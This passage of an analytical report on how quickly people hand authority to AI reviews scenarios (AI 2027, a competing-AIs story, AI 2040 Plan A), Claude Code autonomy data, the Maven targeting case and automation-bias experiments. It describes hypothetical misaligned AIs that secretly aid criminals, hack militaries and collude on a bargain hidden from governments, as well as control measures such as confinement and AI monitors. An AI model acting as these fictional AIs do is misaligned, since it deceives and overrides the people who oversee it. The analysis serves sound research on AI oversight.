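The next steps are much less convincing. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists, and some governments use it for policing and cyberdefence and see crime fall sharply. Before the end of November, many countries have put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. The scenario's explanation is that desperate leaders are the most willing to hand over power. But the move from low-stakes tasks to missiles takes at most three weeks, while shoppers in *AI 2027* took a few years to trust an agent with a small purchase. Fear of war could shorten the process a great deal, but someone would still have to connect the AI to the weapons, and no general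 in the scenario asks for a trial first.

Refusing also achieves little, because Agent-4 hacks the military software of countries that turn it down. In an exercise based on this episode, players would get nearly the same result whether they accepted or refused.

In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The White House is inclined to carry on. Elara-3, the AI it trusts, persuades it to make a deal instead, arguing that hostile AIs are behind the threats and don't fear retaliation as human leaders would. The AIs have already negotiated terms among themselves. Deep-2, the successor to China's Deep-1, will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the US and its allies the last quarter. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, which accepts. The other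 two AIs tell their governments only about the arms-control treaty that accompanies the deal.

American leaders have heard the terms they are agreeing to, but Chinese leaders agree to the treaty without being shown its most important clause. In spring 2028 an AI called Consensus-1 starts enforcing both the treaty and the secret bargain, and by the end of the year it runs on most of the world's AI chips.

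### AI 2040: Plan A

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, explains its main convention in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors stipulate that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and sometimes tries to thwart America. They therefore assume American consent throughout, but they argue that China would consent too, partly on the grounds that it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

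The US and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each can inspect. They then raise the permitted capability of AI in step until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of the best human experts. For the next several years, the AIs work on alignment while people treat them as possibly hostile. Guards search anyone who enters or leaves the data centres, and network links are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these AIs do and report suspicious behaviour to humans.

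The handover comes in 2040, at the end of this period. By 2037, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the scenario has reliable lie detectors for AIs. The 2038 chapter is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science". By then, developers have a standard procedure for training AIs to be honest, and can write goals directly into an AI's code instead of hoping that training instils them. The 2039 chapter is titled "Beginning to Trust AIs".

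Alexander describes a partial handover, in which AIs take over a "sovereignty layer" of government and humans keep a "policy layer". The American president and China's leader still run daily affairs, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them if either leader attempted a coup and ordered a strike. On the five-point scale, control of the missiles has reached level 4, while control of a tax bill may still be at level 1 or 2.

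The authors argue for this step because they think that, after a decade of alignment work, the remaining dangers come mostly from humans who might break the deal, cheat on it or start a war. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo gave the related reason that two countries can't rely on each other's future leaders to keep a promise, but might rely on an AI they had suitably trained to keep it.

The date is less firm than the title suggests. *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary from 2026, describes the handover as conditional on certainty that the AIs are fully aligned. In the story, an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only for narrative flow, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they want that long to be sure it is safe.

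The public's consent is the least secure part of the handover. Alexander attributes the political will for so many good decisions to AI forecasters, who will advise voters, politicians and journalists and convince them of which policies would go well. By 2040, the people who have to judge whether AIs deserve final authority will have spent years forming their views with AI help. The advice may be excellent, and the authors expect open research to make hidden biases easier to find. But a public that relies on AI for its view of AI has no independent check unless someone builds one, and the handover needs such a check more than any earlier decision did.

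The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the chance that lie detection will work in time at about 70%. Even a working lie detector would pass an AI that sincerely but wrongly believes it shares human values. The reviewer also thinks the authors avoid saying that the handover would be wise. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one author wrote more directly that by the time of the epilogue, people should in practice mostly be handing off to the AIs. The same author agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough for this may be very hard, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

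### Dates, intervals and causes

None of the scenarios uses the five-point scale, so the levels below are interpretations of what each one describes. Each interval is the time since the previous row of the same scenario, except that the intervals for both endings of *AI 2027* start in September 2027.

| Date | Who hands over what | Level | Months since last rise | Cause given | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
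| ***AI 2027*** | | | | | |
| A few years from mid-2025 | Shoppers let agents make small purchases | 2 to 3 | – | Good record | Argued briefly |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor | 2 to 3 | About 26, from mid-2025 | Competition; apparent loyalty | Argued |
| 2028, racing ending | US officials let Agent-5 into the economy and armed forces | 3 to 4 | 4 to 15 | Competition; persuasion | Argued |
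| July 2028, other ending | The Oversight Committee lets Safer-4 negotiate a treaty | 2 on paper, 3 in practice | 10 | Good record; persuasion | Argued |
| **Competing AIs** | | | | | |
| May–June 2027 | A hospital network lets Neuro-2 change its medicine software | 2 to 3 | – | Competition among AI companies | Assumed for the hospital |
| By early October 2027 | DeepCent lets Deep-1 run its research | 3 | About 4 | None | Assumed |
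| Mid-November 2027 | A dozen or more governments give Agent-4 minor tasks | 0 to 2 | About 1 | Persuasion; fear of the US | Argued at length |
| Late November 2027 | Many of them give it weapons targeting | 2 to 3 or 4 | Less than 1 | Desperation | Mostly assumed |
| December 2027 | The White House accepts a deal the AIs negotiated | 1 to 2 | About 1 | Threat of war; persuasion | Argued; other governments deceived |
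| Spring 2028 | Governments let Consensus-1 enforce the treaty | 4 | 3 to 5 | Treaty | Argued, with a secret clause |
| ***AI 2040*** | | | | | |
| 2039 | People begin to trust AIs they had confined | About 2, with more trust | – | Alignment research | Argued for experts |
| 2040 | Governments give AIs final say over nuclear weapons | 4 for weapons | About 12 | Treaty; alignment research | Assumed for the US and the public |

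AI systems gain control fastest in these stories when governments are afraid. In the competing-AIs scenario, governments that fear the US or a war take each step within about a month, while rises based on a good record take ten months for the Oversight Committee and a few years for shoppers. The fastest rise, from minor tasks to missiles, is also among the most thinly argued. Fear could plausibly have this effect, but the authors chose both the threats and the responses, so the table doesn't measure how quickly real governments would act.

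### Objections to the pace and form of AI 2040

The most useful criticism of *AI 2040* is Richard Ngo's *Selective Optimism* (July 2026). Ngo had helped improve *AI 2040* and had spent a year as a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project. The project paid for the critique and asked Ngo to post it alongside the launch, but didn't review it first. Ngo warned readers not to treat it as fully unbiased.

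Ngo would want a far slower handover, because going from a science of alignment in 2038 to handing control to AI in 2040 seems extremely abrupt to him. Even if experts become confident, most ordinary people couldn't understand the process and consent to it in that time. A coordinated handover also seems to require international regulators to run it, but the citizens of each country might want to decide how much influence AI should have there. American voters, for example, would have at most one national election, the midterms of November 2038, between the scientific breakthrough and the start of 2040.

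By then, people in the story have lived with very capable AIs for most of a decade. That experience would help, but those AIs were confined and other systems watched them closely. Before 2038, the public has no good evidence about how AIs would behave with final authority, and it has little time to examine the evidence once it arrives.

Ngo's second complaint is that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast", somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation, so readers can't tell which parts the authors want, which they tolerate and which they dislike but included for realism. A handover in 2040 could be the best outcome they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one people would most easily accept. Ngo also worried that if safety advocates published a scenario with a faster handover than almost anyone else endorses, slower options would look politically impossible.

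Mowshowitz reports that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and that Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement should help those who read it. But the authors' preference supports Ngo's point. If they want a slower handover than the one they depicted, they chose its pace for realism, and a reader of the main story would probably take it for advice.

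Ngo had advised the authors to remove every date after the deal takes effect, since progress from then on depends on things nobody can predict, such as what citizens vote for. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a story has to pick one path, and critics would have mocked a scenario with no dates. An exercise designer can avoid the problem by tying the handover to a condition. The facilitator might announce that governments will hand over the missiles once three independent laboratories have failed to make the AI disobey, and let the players argue about whether that is enough. (Ngo also doubts that AI's abilities will turn into real-world power as fast as the authors expect, which is a separate dispute.)

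Other readers think the scenario is too slow. One commenter on the launch post found it hard to believe that humanity would still have a choice about handing over power ten years after the arrival of millions of human-level AIs and public algorithms. The scenario seemed to them like science fiction that delays the takeover to make room for human plot twists. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post raised a related worry, that a covert project might find a far more efficient design. The reply was that sudden breakthroughs of that kind, using much less computing power than the leading projects, seem rare.

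That reply deals with secret rivals but not with the influence that the approved AIs would gain by doing most of the research and advising most of the voters. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced an interview with Kokotajlo in August 2026, describe the plan as a cautious decade that keeps everything reversible. In effect, the reader doubts that people could still reverse anything by 2038, even if every chip were where it should be.

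Mowshowitz sees criticism of the plan as both too fast and too slow as a sign that the scenario gets something right. This is weak evidence at best, since a plan can be too fast for the public to consent to and also too slow to keep humans in charge. If both criticisms are correct, no date in between would resolve them, and the plan would need stronger ways for people to keep power while they decide.

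### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to hand off trust too early and decisions too late, as Kokotajlo set out in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. They would trust AIs while the risks still outweigh the benefits, but insist on a human in the loop long after that person mostly gets in the way. There could then be a period when AIs control their own data centres and improve themselves, so they could take over if they tried, while people still refuse to let them solve problems that they would solve better and faster.

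The project isn't confident about this. As the comparison with a charity's chief executive suggests, people might have good reason to keep making decisions even when they trust an AI not to betray them, because its values may differ from theirs.

The scenarios illustrate the first half of the view well. In September 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, which is misaligned. DeepCent makes the same mistake with Deep-1, and a dozen governments make it with Agent-4, some within a month of first hearing from it. In each case the authors decided in advance that the AI was untrustworthy, so the stories show what premature trust could lead to, but not how common it would be.

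The scenarios give the second half much less support. In *AI 2027*, the committee falls silent ten months after the handover of trust. Its members' earlier objections wasted time, but the delay leads to no disaster. In the racing ending, handing over decisions sooner would only have brought the officials' deaths forward. The governments that give Agent-4 their missiles hand over trust and decisions at the same time, and both far too early.

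The closest any decision comes to being too late is in December 2027, when the White House is inclined to ignore the threats until Elara-3 persuades it not to. But Elara-3 only gives advice, and the humans take it in time. *AI 2040* gives the best reason to fear late handovers, which is its concern about human leaders with nuclear weapons. In its scenario, however, the handover happens on schedule, so nobody is harmed by a delay.

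To illustrate the second half, a scenario would need a trustworthy AI that recommends, say, closing a port to stop an epidemic, and a committee that takes three weeks to approve the closure while people die. The committee shouldn't know that the AI is trustworthy. Otherwise the choice would be too easy, and the story would leave out the reason real officials might have for the delay.

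## How much authority people and organisations hand over now

Scenario designers decide how fast their characters hand over power to AI systems. To base that decision on the real world, they need to know how much authority AI systems have today and how quickly that has changed. There is good evidence for one group, programmers who use AI agents. For soldiers and officials there are a few well-reported incidents, and for most other decisions there is very little evidence.

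### Why figures on use don't measure authority

The most widely quoted figures measure how many people and businesses use AI. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey asked companies about results instead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share hadn't grown.

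At one hypothetical insurance company, 100 clerks use a chatbot every day to tidy up their letters. At another, nobody opens a chatbot, but an AI rejects claims overnight and the staff see only those that lead to complaints. Gallup would count 100 daily users at the first company and perhaps none at the second. The Census Bureau would count each as one business that uses AI. McKinsey might detect a profit from AI at the second, but the first could save just as much money with an AI that stays at level 1, where it only advises.

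These surveys cover people and companies, but authority is held over individual decisions. To measure it, a survey would have to ask what share of claims the AI settled, how many of those staff reversed, and how long staff had to reverse them. The existing figures do put a loose limit on how much employees have delegated. Almost half of US employees rarely or never use AI at work, so they can't have delegated much to it themselves, though their employers may have.

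### Coding agents

Use of AI coding agents has grown fast. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic can observe how people supervise Claude Code, so, unusually, there are also figures on how much they let it do.

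Until August 2026, Claude Code was at level 2 by default, asking for permission before each action. Users could move it to level 3 by switching on full automatic approval, which let the agent work until someone interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

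That rise happened within five months. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Few people use any tool that heavily. Some of those who did may have preferred to let the agent work on its own from the start, and more cautious people may have given up long before their 750th session. If so, the doubling overstates how much any one person changed. Anthropic adds that some users may have been replacing a default setting that never suited them.

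Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have moved to level 3 but still use their veto. This is plausible, but the interruption rate covers all sessions, so it doesn't show how closely people watch the sessions they have set to approve everything.

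They also have little time to object, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Hardly anyone watches an agent for 45 minutes, so for those turns people can mostly only inspect the result and decide whether to reject it.

Harder tasks get less supervision. Anthropic also examined agents that other companies build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Across all tasks, people were involved in 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These shares are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review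 the work later.

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is uninformative, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude proposed is more informative. Programmers apparently still decide what the agent should build but approve nearly every individual step.

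Many users had stopped looking at the agent's steps. In June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from a command line had a standing rule that approved some commands in advance, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically any code. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

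Then, on 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The user gets involved if Claude asks for approval, or if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic defended the change partly by citing an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. It also has a commercial interest in less supervision, since customers get more work out of an agent that rarely stops. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

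The move to auto mode gave the AI more authority in some sessions and less in others. For people who had never touched the settings, routine actions went from level 2 to level 3 in a day, even if they used the agent no more than before. But auto mode adds a check for people who used to switch them all off. The software company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permissions entirely.

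An organisation can hand over authority for all its staff at once. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through a central setting. Willison gradually let more changes through without review, but an employee at Garner Health could have had the level of delegation changed for them overnight. An exercise that models delegation only as the user's choice will leave out suppliers and administrators, who may well hand over more authority than anyone else.

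### Inside the AI laboratories

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, but this does not show who makes the decisions. At Anthropic, the average number of times staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have come to trust the agent more, but they could also have stepped in less because it made fewer mistakes, with no change in its authority.

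Auto mode is now also the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, and the company has described three actions that the classifier stopped. In one, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have cut off hundreds of chips in the middle of training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The person who started the session could also have overruled Claude, but only by noticing in time, and such commands take effect in seconds.

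The rewrite of Bun illustrates how removed a person can be from work they are in charge of. Bun is a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, explains how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated its roughly 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. If the new version is about as long as the old one, an engineer working 12 hours a day would have had to read more than a line a second to keep up.

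Nobody reviews code at that speed, so control over the rewrite had to come from checks such as automated tests and comparison with the old program. Decisions about individual lines were at level 3 at most. Replacing the old Bun with the new one was a separate, level 2 decision that could wait for a person's consent. A bad outcome would have been easy to reverse because the old code still existed. Few government decisions come with a working copy of the previous arrangement and a large set of tests.

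Research is harder to place on the scale. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a major result in computer science with no human input. The model was free to choose its approach, but mathematicians can check a proof however it was found. A company would hand over more authority by letting a model decide which experiments get its scarce computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts recruited for the study. This measures the model's ability, and a laboratory that owned such a model could still leave the choice of experiments to its research directors.

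Outsiders have had little evidence of how much authority AI developers give their models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily take over the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the autonomy tests were already too easy for the model. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the conclusion is out of date, but 16 opinions were weak evidence even at the time. They also concerned what the model could do, which is easier to ask about than what staff let it decide.

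People still seem to decide whether to release models, and they sometimes decide against it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. An exercise set in a laboratory today could reasonably start with code at level 3, plans at level 2 and releases at level 1. Its designers would have to assume a level for choosing experiments.

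### Maven and the Minab school

Maven started as a Pentagon effort to have computers classify objects in drone footage. It grew into a digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, the journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment. The current version, made by the data company Palantir, lets staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program. This cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

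Officials describe Maven's authority in different ways. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described tools that sift data for leaders in seconds, in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!. That sounds like level 1. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, which is level 2.

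The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths there, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

Reporters have established a good deal about what went wrong, mostly from unnamed officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in an openly partisan newsletter. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings, but the American targeting database still listed the whole site as military. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a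 system that wasn't connected to the main database.

The Pentagon hasn't confirmed any of this. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. Investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. An official quoted in that story blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed more study. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

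The dispute is about what the AI contributed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on the AI was one of several causes. Staff used to spend hours building and vetting target lists, but with Maven they did it in minutes. Some at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Semafor's sources blame people and old data instead, since a reviewer who saw only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt it. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

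Three sources gave CNN a third version. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's version, in which staff were counting on a warning that never came, but both could be true if they concern different programs or different kinds of warning.

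The difference matters a lot for modelling deference. In Bloomberg's version, people relied on the AI for a check that nobody had assigned to it. In CNN's, people overrode the machine because heeding it would have slowed them down. In neither version did an officer doubt a target and then defer to the AI. Old data can also lead to deaths without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used outdated maps.

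David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision on the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also notes Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site. If Petraeus and Bloomberg are both right, this was level 2, and anyone who vetted or approved the target could have refused it, though by Bloomberg's account those vetting it had only minutes.

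Such a pace leaves little time for checking. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. In a 12-hour shift, one person could give each of 1,000 targets about 43 seconds, and ten people could give each about seven minutes. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site at all. This rough calculation overstates the time pressure in one respect, because staff can vet targets long before a war begins. Anyone who compared old and new satellite pictures could have corrected the Minab file at any time in the nine years after the walls went up.

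So the arrangement was level 2 on paper, and its working level is unknown without a record of which of Maven's recommendations people rejected.

The military responded to the strike partly by using more AI. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded AI checks of intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts think automated comparison with public maps could catch such errors. In the scenario with competing AIs, by contrast, four deaths in a hospital lead NeuroMorph to withdraw its product.

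This doesn't mean the AI gained power over whom to strike. A system that can only raise doubts resembles the classifier in auto mode, and its authority is much less dangerous than that of a system that proposes targets. But the case suggests an exercise shouldn't assume people will take authority back after a disaster. Some players will want to, and others will argue, perhaps correctly, that the AI needs a second AI to check it.

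### The Chinese ship

The other military case of 2026 involved an AI with no formal authority. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) explains that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

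The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

This is level 1 on the scale. The analyst could have overruled the chatbot by checking the manifest, every later reader could have asked where the claim came from, and the commanders could have called off the boarding, as they eventually did. None of the accounts gives the time between the report's release and the recall, but it was long enough for aircraft to launch and for someone to go back to the sources. Deference means acting without that kind of independent check, which in this case came very late.

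A low level of authority therefore gave no protection. The people who launched the aircraft didn't know they were deferring to an AI. They received a document in the usual format and responded as they would have to any other. This matches the example of the president's briefings, on a smaller scale. A facilitator who wants to reproduce this should hand players a normal-looking report and see whether anyone asks how it was made.

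CNN's account relies on four unnamed people. One of them said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have ended with an apology. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. It also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) points out in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in China's state-run Global Times.

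We can't tell from one near miss how often such errors happen. This one became public because someone caught the error and someone else talked to reporters, whereas an error that nobody caught would still look like ordinary intelligence. CNN also found that military and intelligence bodies use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking what the systems produce. Meanwhile, the US military is under pressure to use AI more. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make it an "AI-first" force, with AI support from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.

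### Formal power in government

Governments have for years given computers legal power to make decisions, though mostly on small matters. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Germany is stricter. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgement. In practice such decisions are at level 3, since the computer acts and an official can correct the decision later, often after a complaint.

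These laws suit programs that apply fixed rules, such as checking whether an applicant has paid a fee. The German condition excludes decisions that require weighing one aim against another, which are the kind that cause concern in scenarios.

The best-known attempt to go further is Albania's. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The appointment decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human remained legally answerable. The title alone does not establish Diella's level of authority. To place it on the scale, one would need to know whether Diella or an official chose the winner of an actual tender, and whether anybody could have reversed the choice before the contract was signed.

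An AI system's formal power can therefore be very different from its practical influence. An AI system appointed as a minister may make no decisions, while a chatbot with no role in law can lead people to launch aircraft.

### Rates of change

Only coding agents have figures from which anyone can calculate a rate.

| Type of decision | Level | What changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's single actions, heavy users | 2 to 3 | Automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% of sessions within five months | At least 4 points a month |
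| Standing permission to run commands | 3 | Half of command-line users had granted it by June 2026 | About 4 points a month |
| A coding agent's actions under the new default | 2 to 3 | Anthropic changed the setting for new sessions | One day |
| A coding agent's plans | 2 | Users rejected 39% | None, with only one reading |
| Choice of experiments in a laboratory | Unknown | The AI's ability improved | None |
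| Military targets | 2 on paper | Planning shrank from hours to minutes | None for authority |
| Intelligence reports | 1 | One near miss became public | None |
| Visas, benefits and tenders | Up to 3 | Some laws allow automated decisions | None |

The first two rates are similar, but they don't confirm each other, because one compares people with more and less experience and the other follows all command-line users from week to week. Neither should be extrapolated very far. At one point a week, every command-line user would have a standing rule by about June 2027. That is unlikely, because the people still without one will increasingly be those who considered it and declined.

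For decisions that resemble coding, a designer can reasonably let authority drift from level 2 to level 3 over several months, with a sudden jump if a supplier changes a default. Such decisions are frequent, and people can quickly check most of the results and undo the mistakes. Ordering office supplies might qualify, but approving air strikes and signing treaties don't. Applying the figure of four points a month to those decisions would make a guess look like a measurement.

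The missing rate for targeting wouldn't be hard to produce. Officers already record which targets they approve. If a military also recorded which of the AI's recommendations officers rejected, and how many minutes they spent on each, a few months of figures would show whether approval at level 2 was becoming a formality.

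## Whether people overrule an AI that advises them

In a government office, people may never learn whether the advice an official followed was right. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can plant wrong answers among an AI's recommendations and measure what share of people follow them. That share is the closest thing scenario designers have to a measured deference rate. It ranged from about 8% to about 80% in recent experiments, so the reasons for the variation are more useful than an average.

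The count is an imperfect measure of deference because it includes people who checked incorrect advice and still believed it, and leaves out people who deferred to correct advice.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to the summary of their work in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip their own checks because their attention is limited, and they skip more when they have a lot else to think about. They may then act on bad advice, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The second error apparently occurred when staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

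The same review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw each image along with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

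Other researchers have found the reverse. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people reject an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, set this beside a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, in which people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm and not a person. Rejecting good advice can be disastrous too. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew overruled it and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, as Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) recall in *What is Human in Judgment?*

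These findings conflict less than they seem to. A long run of good advice leads people to stop checking, and a visible mistake leads them to start checking again or abandon the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. In an exercise, a minister should therefore be more willing to follow the AI in the tenth turn than in the second if nothing has gone wrong, and much less willing just after an obvious mistake. A very capable AI might make hardly any mistakes that people notice, and their trust would then grow without interruption.

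### Doctors advised by language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent experiment for setting a rate. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the medical sources it cited, and could then keep or change their own answer.

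According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in one decision in eight. In the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35%). When physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they accepted the correction in only 110 of 171 cases (64%). Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported CORA, but in only 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, since a physician who already half-believed the wrong answer might have read them more generously. Still, the result suggests that checking an AI's evidence is a weak safeguard if the AI also chose the evidence, as it does for the president who relies on its briefings.

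Training in AI doesn't remove the risk that people will follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's leading diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the group given sound advice.

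The 76% covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those three as the other group did, they got about 62% of the sabotaged cases right. The bad advice would then have led them to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right in roughly three out of ten sabotaged cases. This figure doesn't measure how often physicians followed wrong advice, because some of them never looked at it.

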